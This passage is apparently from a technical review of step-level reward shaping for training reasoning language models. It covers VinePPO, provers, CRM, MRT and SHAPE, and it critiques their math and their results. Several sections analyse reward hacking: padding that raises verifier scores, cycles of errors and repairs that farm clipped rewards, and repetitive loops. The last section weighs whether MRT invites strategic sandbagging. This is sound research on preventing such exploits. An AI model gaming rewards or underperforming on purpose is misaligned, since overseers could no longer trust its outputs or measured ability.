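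The researchers attribute the gain over PPO to better value estimates, since they kept PPO's other settings. But by their formulas, the advantage calculation also changed. PPO at $\lambda = 1$ subtracts a learned baseline from the final result, while VinePPO uses a single difference in value and includes the final result only at the last step. Part of the gain may come from removing random variation from later steps, which a single difference does safely only when the value estimates are good.

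Most steps in their data had an advantage near zero. In one problem about a parabola, two steps that complete the square got 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six got 0. The method can give odd results. In a simple sum of fractions, one correct line got −0.3 and the next got 0.4. If each value came from nine completions, the difference between two values could have a standard deviation of up to 0.24 from chance alone, so these results may be largely noise.

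Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, evaluated fewer prefixes. For short solutions, their method forms segments that each contain five tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9, regardless of line breaks. These are places where the solution could have gone another way. The trainer samples nine completions at each segment boundary, then applies the segment's advantage only to the uncertain tokens, a restriction they call a probability mask.

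They trained RhoMath on GSM8K and also tried the mask with GRPO.

| Method | Without mask (%) | With mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| Segment differences | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The mask alone provides almost 8 of the 11 points gained over GRPO. Value differences add 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. Segments with two uncertain tokens did slightly better than those with five, and those with 100 did much worse.

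Sampling nine completions at every boundary takes too much compute for long solutions, so Guo and colleagues use a tree. The policy generates six continuations of 600 tokens from the question, six more from each of those, and six endings from each of the results, making 216 solutions. A node's value is the average of its children's values, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of the node and its siblings. That average is also the estimated value of their shared prefix, so the advantage is still a forward difference. Unlike VinePPO, the method also trains on the continuations it samples to estimate values.

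Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH, first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000, and tested it on MATH-500.

| Token limit in the test | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | Tree method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The gain falls from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the token limit rises, so the model mainly learned to reach answers in fewer tokens, and the set of problems it could solve changed little. This is useful evidence that rewarding value differences discourages padding, since the true difference is zero for text that leaves the chance of success unchanged. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the differences, because the tree method used the mask and the GRPO run did not.

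### Group normalisation

If a GRPO trainer adds up each solution's differences before comparing it with the rest of its group, the intermediate scores cancel and the reward is $S + \Phi(p_T) - \Phi(p_0)$. Every solution in the group has the same $\Phi(p_0)$, so subtracting the group average removes it. If the terminal potential is zero, the advantages are identical to those from the success reward alone. If the finished solution keeps its PRM score, the advantages depend only on that score and the success reward.

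A trainer can preserve the step-level signal by normalising each step reward separately and then adding up the results from each step onwards. This breaks the cancellation. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of all the step rewards in the group. The process part of the reward-to-go becomes

$$
\sum_{k=t}^{T} \frac{F_k - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\Phi(p_T) - \Phi(p_{t-1})}{\sigma} - \frac{(T-t+1)\,\mu}{\sigma}.
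$$

The last term depends on how many steps remain. With zero terminal potential, the differences in each solution add up to $-\Phi(p_0)$, so $\mu$ is negative whenever the question's potential is positive. Every extra step then earns a bonus, even if it leaves the score unchanged.

For example, a group might contain two correct solutions to a question with a potential of 0.5. The differences in the first are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.9. The second has three filler steps before the end, so its differences are 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 and −0.9. Both add up to −0.5. The mean over all nine steps is −0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so each filler step gets about 0.25 after normalisation. The short solution then totals −0.38 and the padded one +0.38, although subtraction had made their totals equal.

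If finished solutions keep their scores and those scores are mostly higher than the question's, $\mu$ is positive and every extra step reduces the reward. This resembles the rule that led Rahman and colleagues' model to put its whole solution into one step. Dividing by $\sigma$ without subtracting $\mu$ would keep the cancellation within each group, but would still change how much weight each question gets.

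Normalisation also limits what researchers can claim from the 1999 theorem. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about images by writing code, for instance to crop or enlarge part of a picture. During training, the model must give a short answer before it runs the code and another after it has studied the result. A checker, rather than a PRM, gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if there is none. The trainer takes the second score minus the first as the value of using the tool, and normalises this value across a group of eight solutions.

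Feng and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping but call the derivation "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because GRPO normalises the difference over whole solutions and the short answers only approximate the value of a state. Another gap is that the model writes the reasoning before the tool call, so it can affect the first score, and the trainer gives no reward for an earlier difference that would offset this. A model gets 2 from this reward if it is wrong before the call and right afterwards, but 0 if it was right all along. The trainer also drops this reward when the difference is negative, so only the reward for the final answer can penalise a harmful call.

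Normalising the difference can also give a nonzero value to a tool call that changes nothing. If one call in a group of eight turns a right answer into a wrong one and the other seven change nothing, the differences are −2 and seven zeros. After normalisation, each of the seven useless calls gets about +0.38. Feng and colleagues limit the effect by giving the tool signal a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer.

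Feng and colleagues' experiments still support subtraction. When they rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. The model could raise both scores by writing an answer early, which increased the sum but not the difference. With the sum, the accuracy reward during training rose fastest at first but finished below that of ordinary GRPO. They do not claim that subtraction reduces variance, and they note that the difference between two noisy scores can be noisier than a single outcome reward.

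## What a change in score measures

The meaning of a 0.2 rise in a PRM's score depends on what the PRM estimates. The score can be the probability that the latest step is correct, the probability that the prefix leads to a correct answer, or the log-probability of the reference answer given the prefix.

### One solution under three scorers

A shop cuts a price by 15%, then cuts the new price by 20%, which brings it to $187. The problem is to find the original price, which was $275. The table shows a wrong solution with invented scores, with each change from the previous row in brackets.

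| Step | Text | Step is correct | Prefix leads to correct answer | Log-probability of "275" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Question alone | – | 0.50 | −6.0 |
| 1 | We need the price before both cuts | 0.98 | 0.50 (0) | −6.0 (0) |
| 2 | The cuts leave 0.85 × 0.80 of the original | 0.96 (−0.02) | 0.75 (+0.25) | −5.5 (+0.5) |
| 3 | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | 0.97 (+0.01) | 0.85 (+0.10) | −2.0 (+3.5) |
| 4 | So the original was 0.68 × 187 = 127.16 | 0.05 (−0.92) | 0.10 (−0.75) | −7.0 (−5.0) |
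| 5 | The answer is $127.16 | 0.92 (+0.87) | 0 (−0.10) | −9.0 (−2.0) |

The difference between two step-correctness scores compares the correctness of consecutive steps, not progress toward the answer. Step 2 correctly sets up the whole calculation but gets −0.02 because it follows another correct step. Step 4 multiplies where it should divide and gets −0.92. Step 5 then gets +0.87 for accurately repeating a wrong result. If the finished solution keeps its score, the last two differences add up to −0.05, so using the reward-to-go in training cancels almost the whole penalty for the error. Using each difference as an advantage does penalize step 4, but it also strongly encourages step 5.

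A scorer that judged whether the whole prefix was free of errors would keep the score at step 5 near 0.05. The change in score would still be about zero for both the restatement in step 1 and the set-up in step 2.

Rewarding the change in success probability gives the restatement 0 and the set-up 0.25. These numbers depend on which model completes the solution, since a stronger model might succeed from almost any of these prefixes.

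The log-probability of the answer also rises as the solution advances, but it rewards different steps. Step 3 earns seven times as much as step 2, because the scorer measures how likely "275" is to come next, and after step 3 only one division remains. The change in log-probability depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so an increase from 0.1% to 1% earns 2.3, the same as one from 10% to 100%. One pass through a model gives the exact value without sampled completions. However, the value depends on the wording of the answer ("275" or "$275.00"), and if the policy itself supplies the probability, the score changes with every policy update.

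### Progress under a separate prover

In October 2024, PRMs trained on automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over rewards for the outcome alone. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that the scores measured the wrong thing. They proposed rewarding a step for its progress, the change in success probability under a second model called the prover. If $V^\mu(p)$ is the probability that prover $\mu$ reaches the correct answer from prefix $p$, the progress of step $t$ is

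$$A^\mu_t = V^\mu(p_t) - V^\mu(p_{t-1}).$$

Their name for a model that predicts this quantity is a process advantage verifier (PAV). In training, each step has the weight

$$Q^\pi(p_{t-1}, a_t) + \alpha A^\mu_t,$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step and $\alpha$ sets the importance of progress.

The choice of prover affects what the model learns because Setlur and colleagues' gradient gives each step only its own progress and ignores the effect on later steps. If a trainer added up the progress of all the steps, the choice would make no difference. A finished solution has a value of 1 or 0 whatever the prover, so the sum would be $S - V^\mu(p_0)$, and the success reward would count $1+\alpha$ times. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves a general result of this kind, that rewarding steps with the advantage of any policy leaves the best policy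 unchanged. The result doesn't cover Setlur and colleagues' method, because their gradient leaves out the later steps. The paper also constructs a problem in which rewarding steps with success probabilities, without the subtraction, produces a policy whose return is at least 1/3 below the best.

The policy is a poor choice of prover for itself. With $\mu = \pi$, the weight becomes $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi - \alpha V^\pi$. The second term is a baseline, so the average update points in the same direction as with the success reward alone. Setlur and colleagues treat VinePPO's rollout-based values as an example of this case. Their argument concerns the average update, so it doesn't contradict VinePPO's gains, which can come from less noise in the updates.

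### Weak and strong provers

A prover that almost never succeeds has a value near 0 at every prefix, and one that almost always succeeds has a value near 1, so both give almost every step a progress of about 0. Setlur and colleagues control the prover's strength through $K$, the number of attempts the policy makes. Their best-of-$K$ prover keeps a correct attempt if there is one, so if the policy succeeds with probability $q$, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$.

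The next table shows how far apart such a prover places two candidate steps on a hard problem and on an easier one.

| Policy's success after each step | Gap with $K=1$ | Gap with $K=4$ | Gap with $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00001 |

The formula rises with $q$, so a best-of-$K$ prover always ranks steps in the same order as the policy's own success probability. It does change how much weight training puts on hard prefixes compared with easy ones. A prover based on a different model can rank the steps differently.

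A toy experiment tested provers of varying strength. The policy had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden run of five tokens, and received a reward only for including the whole run. With a prover of medium strength, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave no benefit.

### The theorem on complementary provers

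Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if it clearly separates the policy's candidate steps and doesn't disagree too much with the policy about which are better. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns one update with a small learning rate $\beta$ and $\alpha = 1$. It claims that the policy's success probability, averaged over prefixes, rises by at least a constant times

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu A^\pi\big)\Big].$$

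The variance measures how well the prover separates the steps. The second term is positive when the prover and the policy agree. (The proof's last lines print a minus sign before this term, but the line above them and the paper's explanation both require a plus.)

The proof also contains a more serious sign error. The bound on improvement should contain the old policy's probabilities minus the new ones, multiplied by the prover's advantages, but the paper has the new minus the old. With the sign corrected, the argument no longer guarantees any gain from the variance. Working out the improvement directly, to first order in the learning rate, gives

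$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big((A^\pi)^2\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu A^\pi\big)\Big].$$

The first term is present without any prover, so the prover contributes only through agreement. The stated bound can't hold for a policy that succeeds at most once in a million attempts from every prefix, because a small update changes its success rate by only a small fraction of that rate, however sharply the prover separates the steps.

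Much of the intuition still holds. A prover whose advantages don't vary contributes nothing, and one whose advantages oppose the policy's does harm. A weak prover can still help a stronger policy if their advantages agree. On hard prefixes, a best-of-$K$ prover's advantages are roughly $K$ times the policy's, so its contribution grows in proportion to $K$. The paper's claim that it grows with $K^2$ relied on the variance term.

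### A step that restates the question

Setlur and colleagues also trained a model using the prover's success probability instead of its progress, with $Q^\pi + \alpha Q^\mu$. The model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 members could form, it restated the question, wrote out the right formula and then answered 104005 instead of 12,650. The researchers say that such policies fail to solve the questions, although one of their four examples correctly gives $5n+10$ as the sum of five consecutive integers starting at $n$.

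A strong prover can solve the problem after a step that merely restates it, so the step gets a high score. The prover could solve the problem just as well before the step, so the change in score is about zero. In an exact calculation, rewarding the score and rewarding the change would produce the same average update, because the two rewards differ by a baseline. Setlur and colleagues attribute the failure of rewarding the score to noise: with limited samples, a model can settle on an easy step that always earns a positive reward before it finds better ones.

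### Training the verifiers and using them

To train a verifier, the researchers sampled solutions and found promising prefixes from which some attempts went wrong. In each failed attempt, they identified the first step that reduced the estimated chance of success to zero. They then sampled 20 completions from each prefix up to that step and recorded the fraction that succeeded. They used the resulting labelled prefixes, more than 300,000 for each policy, to fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The change between the model's successive predictions measures progress, and the best-of-$K$ formula converts the predictions to those for a stronger prover without new data. Sampling more solutions helped more than sampling extra completions per prefix when the sampling budget was small, but less when it was larger.

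The verifiers were first used in beam search, which extends several prefixes and keeps the highest-scoring results. The candidates follow different prefixes, so they don't share a starting score. In one example, ranking by success probability kept a step that lowered its prefix's chances by 0.05 and discarded one that raised its prefix's chances by 0.20. Adding progress to the score can correct this.

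On MATH, beam search with a best-of-4 prover was 8–10% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing among them with an outcome model. The abstract reports that it was also 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient, while the results section reports 10 times for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies and 5 times for the 27-billion one. For the smallest policy, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27-billion-parameter policy did better with the 9-billion model as its prover than with itself.

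In the reinforcement learning experiments, which kept the verifiers fixed, accuracy rose over the starting policies by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter model. This was more than 7% above training on outcomes alone, though the figure in the abstract is more than 6%. Training with progress rewards reached the outcome-only accuracy about six times faster. The model trained this way was also more likely to find at least one correct answer in up to 128 attempts. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only model did worse on this measure than the original fine-tuned model.

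The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though both soon became stronger than it. The smaller policy had started from a further-tuned version of that model, so early in training, its progress under the prover would have been close to its own advantage. Rewarding a policy for its own advantage affects the noise in its updates but not their average direction. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from less noisy updates. The toy experiment used nearly exact values, so it is better evidence that the prover has a separate effect.

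Later evidence supports measuring progress more than it supports using a separate prover. *SiLR* (2026) studies agents that use tools to clear violations of operating constraints. One of the rewards it analyses gives an agent 4.0 for taking eight steps that achieve nothing, but 1.5 for recovering in three steps. Rewards for reducing the violations' severity give a stalled agent about zero. A Qwen3-8B model trained on one such progress reward recovered in 14 of 15 held-out scenarios, up from 9 before training. This reward measures the state of the task directly, without a prover.

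### Conditional Reward Modeling

In September 2025, Zhang, Shan and colleagues took another approach with Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the method whose step reward is $\log(1-h(t))$, where $h(t)$ is the chance that step $t$ is fatal if no earlier step was. For the first fatal error to fall at step $t$, every earlier step must survive and step $t$ must fail, which has probability

$$p(t) = h(t)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\big(1-h(k)\big).$$

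$S(T)$ is the probability of reaching the end without a fatal error, which by definition is also the probability that the final answer is correct, so the step scores are tied to the outcome. For a correct solution, training minimises $-\log S(T)$. For a wrong one with its first fatal error at step $z$, it minimises $-\log(1-S(T)) - \log p(z)$, so the scorer must both predict the failure and locate the error.

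Training CRM to locate the error improved its choices among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. Accuracy was 38.2% without the term for $p(z)$, 47.6% when that term was used for a tenth of the available data, and 56.6% when it was used for all of the data.

$S(t)$ starts at 1 for every question, however hard, and never rises, so before the end it is not the policy's chance of success. In the price example, the restatement and the set-up would both earn about 0, although only the set-up makes success more likely. Because $S(t)$ never rises, a step also cannot earn a reward for looking sound after an error. In case studies, Zhang, Shan and colleagues found that PQM, a PRM trained to rank steps, could give high scores after a fatal error, while CRM's scores stayed low.

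CRM rewards each step with the change in score from the previous step, so the intermediate scores act only as a baseline. On average, training raises the predicted chance that the finished solution is correct, so CRM's resistance to reward hacking must come mainly from the quality of that final prediction.

The researchers measured repetition with a score based on the share of two- and three-word sequences that had already appeared. The score rose almost to its maximum of 1 with the ordinary PRM and PQM, but not with CRM. In one response about an arithmetic sequence, the model worked correctly up to the last calculation, then repeatedly wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" and ended with lines containing only "Let" or "Let9".

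The 2026 conference version by Zhang, Shan and colleagues adds a run that uses only the success reward. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Scorer | Reward for each step | Success reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | score | no | 36.9 |
| Ordinary PRM | log of score | no | 35.3 |
| CRM | $1-h(t)$ | no | 36.8 |
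| CRM | $\log(1-h(t))$ | no | 48.5 |
| None | none | yes | 43.7 |
| CRM | $\log(1-h(t))$ | yes | 49.7 |

The ordinary PRM with logarithms is the most informative comparison. Its rewards, like CRM's, are logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1, so filler can't earn a positive reward. Its accuracy is still 13 points lower than CRM's, so the advantage must come from how CRM trains its scorer. The run with $1-h(t)$ uses CRM's scorer, but its rewards don't add up to $\log S(T)$, so they lose their connection to the final outcome.

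These averages call for some caution, because CRM's lead over the success reward falls from 4.9 points to 2.3 without the two small AIME test sets. The log-PRM and $1-h(t)$ runs also have identical scores on four benchmarks, which would be a surprising coincidence for separately trained models. Zhang, Shan and colleagues report that responses became very short in both runs, which is odd for $1-h(t)$ because it gives a positive reward for each extra step.

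### Calibration

A success score is calibrated if, for example, prefixes that score 0.8 lead to a correct answer 80% of the time. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned PRMs can be biased and miscalibrated. A constant bias cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but a bias that varies with the score doesn't. Suppose a PRM scores prefixes with true values of 0.2 and 0.4 as 0.05 and 0.15, and prefixes with true values of 0.7 and 0.8 as 0.75 and 0.95. The step from 0.7 to 0.8 then earns a reward of 0.20, twice that of the step from 0.2 to 0.4, even though it makes half as much progress. Setlur and colleagues balanced their training data between prefixes with success estimates above and below 0.5. This keeps the more common group from dominating training, but it can also shift the predicted probabilities.

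Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful score differences between steps. A PRM that gave every prefix the average success rate for its question would be perfectly calibrated, but every difference would be zero.

### Noise in the difference

If the errors in two successive scores have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error in their difference is

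$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Suppose a step raises the true chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55. With 20 independent completions for each prefix, as in Setlur and colleagues' training labels, the standard error is 0.11 for each estimate and 0.16 for the difference between them. That is about three times the true gain, and the step appears to reduce the chance of success about 32% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the true gain would take about 800 completions per prefix.

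A trained PRM smooths out some of this noise by learning from many similar prefixes. Successive prefixes also share most of their text, so the errors in their scores may be similar and partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The next table assumes that a PRM's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and that the true change between steps has a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Correlation between successive errors | Standard deviation of the difference's error | Share of variation in differences that is real |
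|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 56% |

If the true success probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across all prefixes, 90% of the variation in this PRM's scores comes from real differences between prefixes. The same PRM can therefore look accurate across solutions and still be a poor measure of individual steps, much as Kazemnejad and colleagues found with PPO's critic. A best-of-$K$ prover doesn't solve this problem because, on a hard prefix, the formula enlarges small errors by about the same factor as small real differences.

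Errors from fresh completions average out over many training samples. A fixed PRM makes the same error on the same text every time, so if a phrase raises the score by 0.1 without helping, a trainer that uses single differences as advantages rewards the phrase whenever the model writes it. The direction of the error therefore matters as well as its size. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures both before training, for rules that allow or block an agent's actions. It compares a deliberately degraded verifier with an exact process reward and claims that the results predict how training will behave. Mathematics rarely offers an exact reward for each step, but researchers could approximate this check by sampling hundreds of completions from each of a small set of prefixes.

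## Exploits that survive the subtraction

With forward differences, a filler step that leaves the score unchanged earns exactly 0. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the differences over a whole solution add up to $\Phi(p_T) - \Phi(p_0)$, which can't exceed 1 however many steps the model writes. Filler that raises the score can still earn a reward within that limit, and both guarantees can fail if the trainer alters the differences before adding them up.

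### Filler that raises the score

Suppose a PRM scores a partial solution at 0.6, and the model adds "Let me check this carefully", which raises the score to 0.8 without helping. The model gets a reward of 0.2 for that step. Repeating the line adds reward only if the score rises further, and because the score can't exceed 1, filler can add at most 0.4 in total. Rewarding raw scores would instead give about 0.8 for every repetition. But the 0.4 limit applies to a single solution, and the model can use the line in every solution it writes.

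When training uses the reward-to-go, the model is rewarded for a gain in PRM score only if the gain lasts to the end of the solution. Persuasive text therefore works best in the last line, where no later step can lower the score. A wrong solution that raises its score from 0.3 to 0.9 by announcing that every step is right gains 0.6. That is less than the success reward of 1, but when every solution in a group is wrong, such gains are the only differences in reward, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies them.

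### Drops and recoveries

The score can return to an earlier value even though the language model never returns to an earlier prefix. For example, the language model might write a false line that lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.2, then retract it and bring the score back to 0.6. The next table shows the reward for these steps.

| Rule | Drop | Recovery | One cycle | Ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
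| Plain difference | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative differences set to 0 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

When the reward is the plain difference in scores between steps, making an error and then fixing it earns nothing if the score returns to its starting value. But if the process reward model (PRM) gives higher scores to self-correction, the score might go from 0.6 before the error to 0.7 after the repair. The model then earns 0.1 for adding filler that raises the score.

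Setting negative differences to zero stops the rewards from telescoping. Three cycles then earn 1.2, more than a correct answer worth 1, and thirteen cycles earn 5.2, more than a correct answer at Gao and colleagues' weight of 5. The same fault made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle go round in circles. Zeroing negative differences is not the same as Gao and colleagues' Clip, which caps the scores before any subtraction. The fault matters most when the trainer uses the reward-to-go, because the false line gets credit for the recovery that follows. If each difference serves as its own step's advantage, the false line gets 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

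Clipping can also reward padding when the true chance of success never drops. If a trainer estimates each score from eight completions and the true chance stays at 0.5, the estimates still vary randomly. Clipping removes the penalty for falls but not the reward for rises, so each filler step earns about 0.1 on average.

### Neutral filler and discounting

A reward of zero doesn't discourage filler. With undiscounted differences, adding fifty neutral steps to a solution leaves its total reward unchanged. Filler can also spread by chance, because when a padded solution is correct, the success reward makes all its steps more likely, including the padding. These effects average out over many samples, but a training run has a limited number, and nothing in the reward favors shorter solutions.

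A discount doesn't supply the missing penalty, because the exact return later repays the immediate cost of $(1-\gamma)\Phi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 0.9, that cost is 0.009. If the model answers at once and the finished solution has a potential of 0, the shaping reward for the final step is −0.9. If it writes one filler step first, the total is

$$-0.009 + 0.99 \times (-0.9) = -0.9.$$

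Filler delays the success reward, reducing its value from 1 to 0.99, but that would happen without any shaping. The shaping penalty is permanent only if the trainer credits each step with its own difference and ignores the later ones.

### MRT

Reasoning models often keep writing after more text has stopped helping. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, measured this in a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They divided its reasoning into episodes at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", stopped the model after a given number of episodes, and told it to answer. In solutions with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy didn't rise steadily with more reasoning and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers worked better than continuing to reason.

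Their method, MRT, uses as its potential the chance that the model answers correctly if it has to stop thinking now. They define the progress of an episode as the forward difference of this potential. The reinforcement learning version works with complete continuations instead of single episodes. For each question, the trainer:

- samples some reasoning from a recent copy of the model and cuts it after a random number of episodes;
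- samples several forced answers at the cut, to estimate the potential there;
- lets the current model continue from the cut to a final answer, several times;
- trains on these continuations, with a success reward plus a bonus for progress.

The prefix before the cut is the same for every continuation. As *SHAPE* describes the method, the weight on segment $k$ is

$$A_k = S + \alpha\big(S - \Phi(p_{k-1})\big) = (1+\alpha)S - \alpha\Phi(p_{k-1}),$$

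where $S$ is the success reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The potential comes from before the segment, so it is only a baseline. On this reading, MRT's average update points the same way as an update on the success reward from the same prefixes. Its benefit must come from less noise or from starting at random points in the reasoning. There may be a further effect, because Qu and colleagues' main text puts the forced answers in the same group as the continuations. Training would then also compare stopping with going on, although their pseudocode uses the forced answers only for measurement.

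The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before (%) | GRPO (%) | Length penalty (%) | MRT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 50.8 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | – | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues describe MRT's improvement as two to three times GRPO's. The ratio is correct, but GRPO gained so little that MRT leads by only about one point. Both starting models had already been trained with reinforcement learning or had learned from a model that was, which left less room for improvement.

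MRT had little effect on length, as one would expect from a reward that neither adds nor subtracts points for unhelpful text. During training, responses stayed at around 5,000 tokens under both methods and were slightly shorter with MRT. An explicit length penalty shortened them much more but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

### SHAPE's reasoning tax

In April 2026, *SHAPE* combined the forward difference with a charge for length. The trainer splits each solution into a fixed number of segments, eight for the smaller models, at points where the model was unsure of its next token. At each boundary it samples eight forced answers of at most 16 tokens and takes the fraction that are correct as the potential. The weight on segment $k$ is

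$$A_k = S + \alpha\big(\gamma_k\Phi(p_k) - \Phi(p_{k-1})\big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$. The discount depends on the segment's length $L_k$:

$$\gamma_k = 1 - (1-\gamma_{\min})\,\min\left(1,\; \frac{L_k}{L_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

The value of $\gamma$ falls steadily from 1 as the segment gets longer, reaching a floor of $\gamma_{\min} = 0.9$ at a chosen reference length $L_{\text{ref}}$. Within a segment, tokens the model was more uncertain about get a larger share of the weight.

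The shaping term equals the plain difference minus $(1-\gamma_k)\Phi(p_k)$, a deduction that the researchers call a reasoning tax. They approximate it using the potential before the segment. A filler segment of the reference length that holds the potential at 0.875 loses 0.0875, or 0.026 after multiplying by $\alpha$. No later reward offsets this loss, because each segment's weight contains only its own shaping term. Additional filler can't avoid the tax by forming new segments, because the number of segments is fixed.

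The tax is proportional to the potential, so it is 0 when the potential is 0. This happens on problems where every forced answer fails, and there the tax stays at 0 however much the model writes. The tax also stops rising once a segment reaches the reference length.

The table compares average accuracy and response length on five mathematics benchmarks. The MRT results come from the *SHAPE* researchers' own training runs.

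| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE was the most accurate method and produced the shortest responses on all three models. It also beat GRPO on graduate-level science questions and programming problems, although the training used only mathematics. The researchers report that training with eight segments takes 17% more resources than training with one.

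Most of the token saving occurs without the tax. For the first model, MRT used 1,479 fewer tokens than GRPO, and SHAPE saved a further 467. On every model, SHAPE's responses were only 10–11% shorter than MRT's. Qu and colleagues found a much smaller difference in length between MRT and GRPO, so the size of the saving may depend on the training set-up.

An ablation on the first model gives more direct evidence about the discount.

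| Discount | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Length-dependent, floor 0.95 | 6,340 | 5,769 |
| Length-dependent, floor 0.9 | 6,164 | 5,425 |
| Length-dependent, floor 0.8 | 5,720 | 5,010 |
| Length-dependent, floor 0.7 | 4,580 | 3,920 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 6,955 | 6,610 |

Lowering the floor on the length-dependent discount makes responses shorter, as intended. A fixed discount of 0.9 applies the maximum penalty to every segment, yet it led to longer responses than any of the length-dependent versions. Because the number of segments is fixed, the model can't reduce that penalty by writing less.

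The researchers report that performance collapsed when the discount's floor was 0.7. They attribute this to the discount being low enough to penalise real progress. For example, a segment that raises the potential from 5/8 to 7/8 gets a reward of $0.7 \times 0.875 - 0.625 = -0.0125$. The discount must exceed 0.875 to keep every such reward positive, including the one for a rise from 7/8 to 1. They call collapse below this level mathematically inevitable, but a floor of 0.8 is also below it, and they report no collapse there. The success reward is also much larger than these penalties. The calculation identifies a plausible problem but doesn't prove that training must fail.

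Because the tax deliberately favours short solutions, SHAPE gives up policy invariance and requires only that every correct solution earn more than every wrong one. In the worst case, a wrong solution raises the potential from 0 to 1 and earns $\alpha$, while a correct one lowers it from 1 to 0 and earns $1-\alpha$. The condition therefore holds if $\alpha$ is below 0.5. SHAPE sets $\alpha$ to 0.3, so a wrong solution can earn at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7. This ranks individual solutions, but training could still favour a policy that succeeds slightly less often and writes shorter text.

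On hard problems, many of the GRPO model's responses ran close to the 32,768-token limit, which the researchers take as a sign of repetitive loops. MRT reduced their number and SHAPE nearly eliminated them. The researchers say the tax forces the model to abandon dead ends early, but the tax is near 0 on a dead end because the potential is near 0. The model may instead have learned to write less on easier problems, and this carried over to hard ones.

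### Evidence for sandbagging

*SHAPE* also claims that MRT encourages "strategic sandbagging", in which a model deliberately lowers its potential to earn a larger bonus for recovering. MRT's bonus is indeed larger after a low potential, so a detour would increase the total bonus if a trainer added up the bonuses of all segments. Suppose a solution's three segments start at potentials of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it ends with a correct answer. Its bonuses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which total 0.27 after multiplying by $\alpha = 0.3$. If the second segment starts at 0.1 instead, the total rises to 0.45.

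In MRT, however, each segment's weight contains only the bonus measured from its own starting point, so the segment that causes the drop gets nothing for the later recovery. For example, a segment might start at a potential of 0.5, with the potential afterwards equal to the true chance of success. If the segment raises the potential to 0.7, its average weight is $1.3 \times 0.7 - 0.15 = 0.76$. If it lowers the potential to 0.1, its average weight is $1.3 \times 0.1 - 0.15 = -0.02$, so training strongly favours the segment that raises it. The incentive to cause a drop is weaker still in Qu and colleagues' pseudocode, because the update doesn't train the text before the cut.

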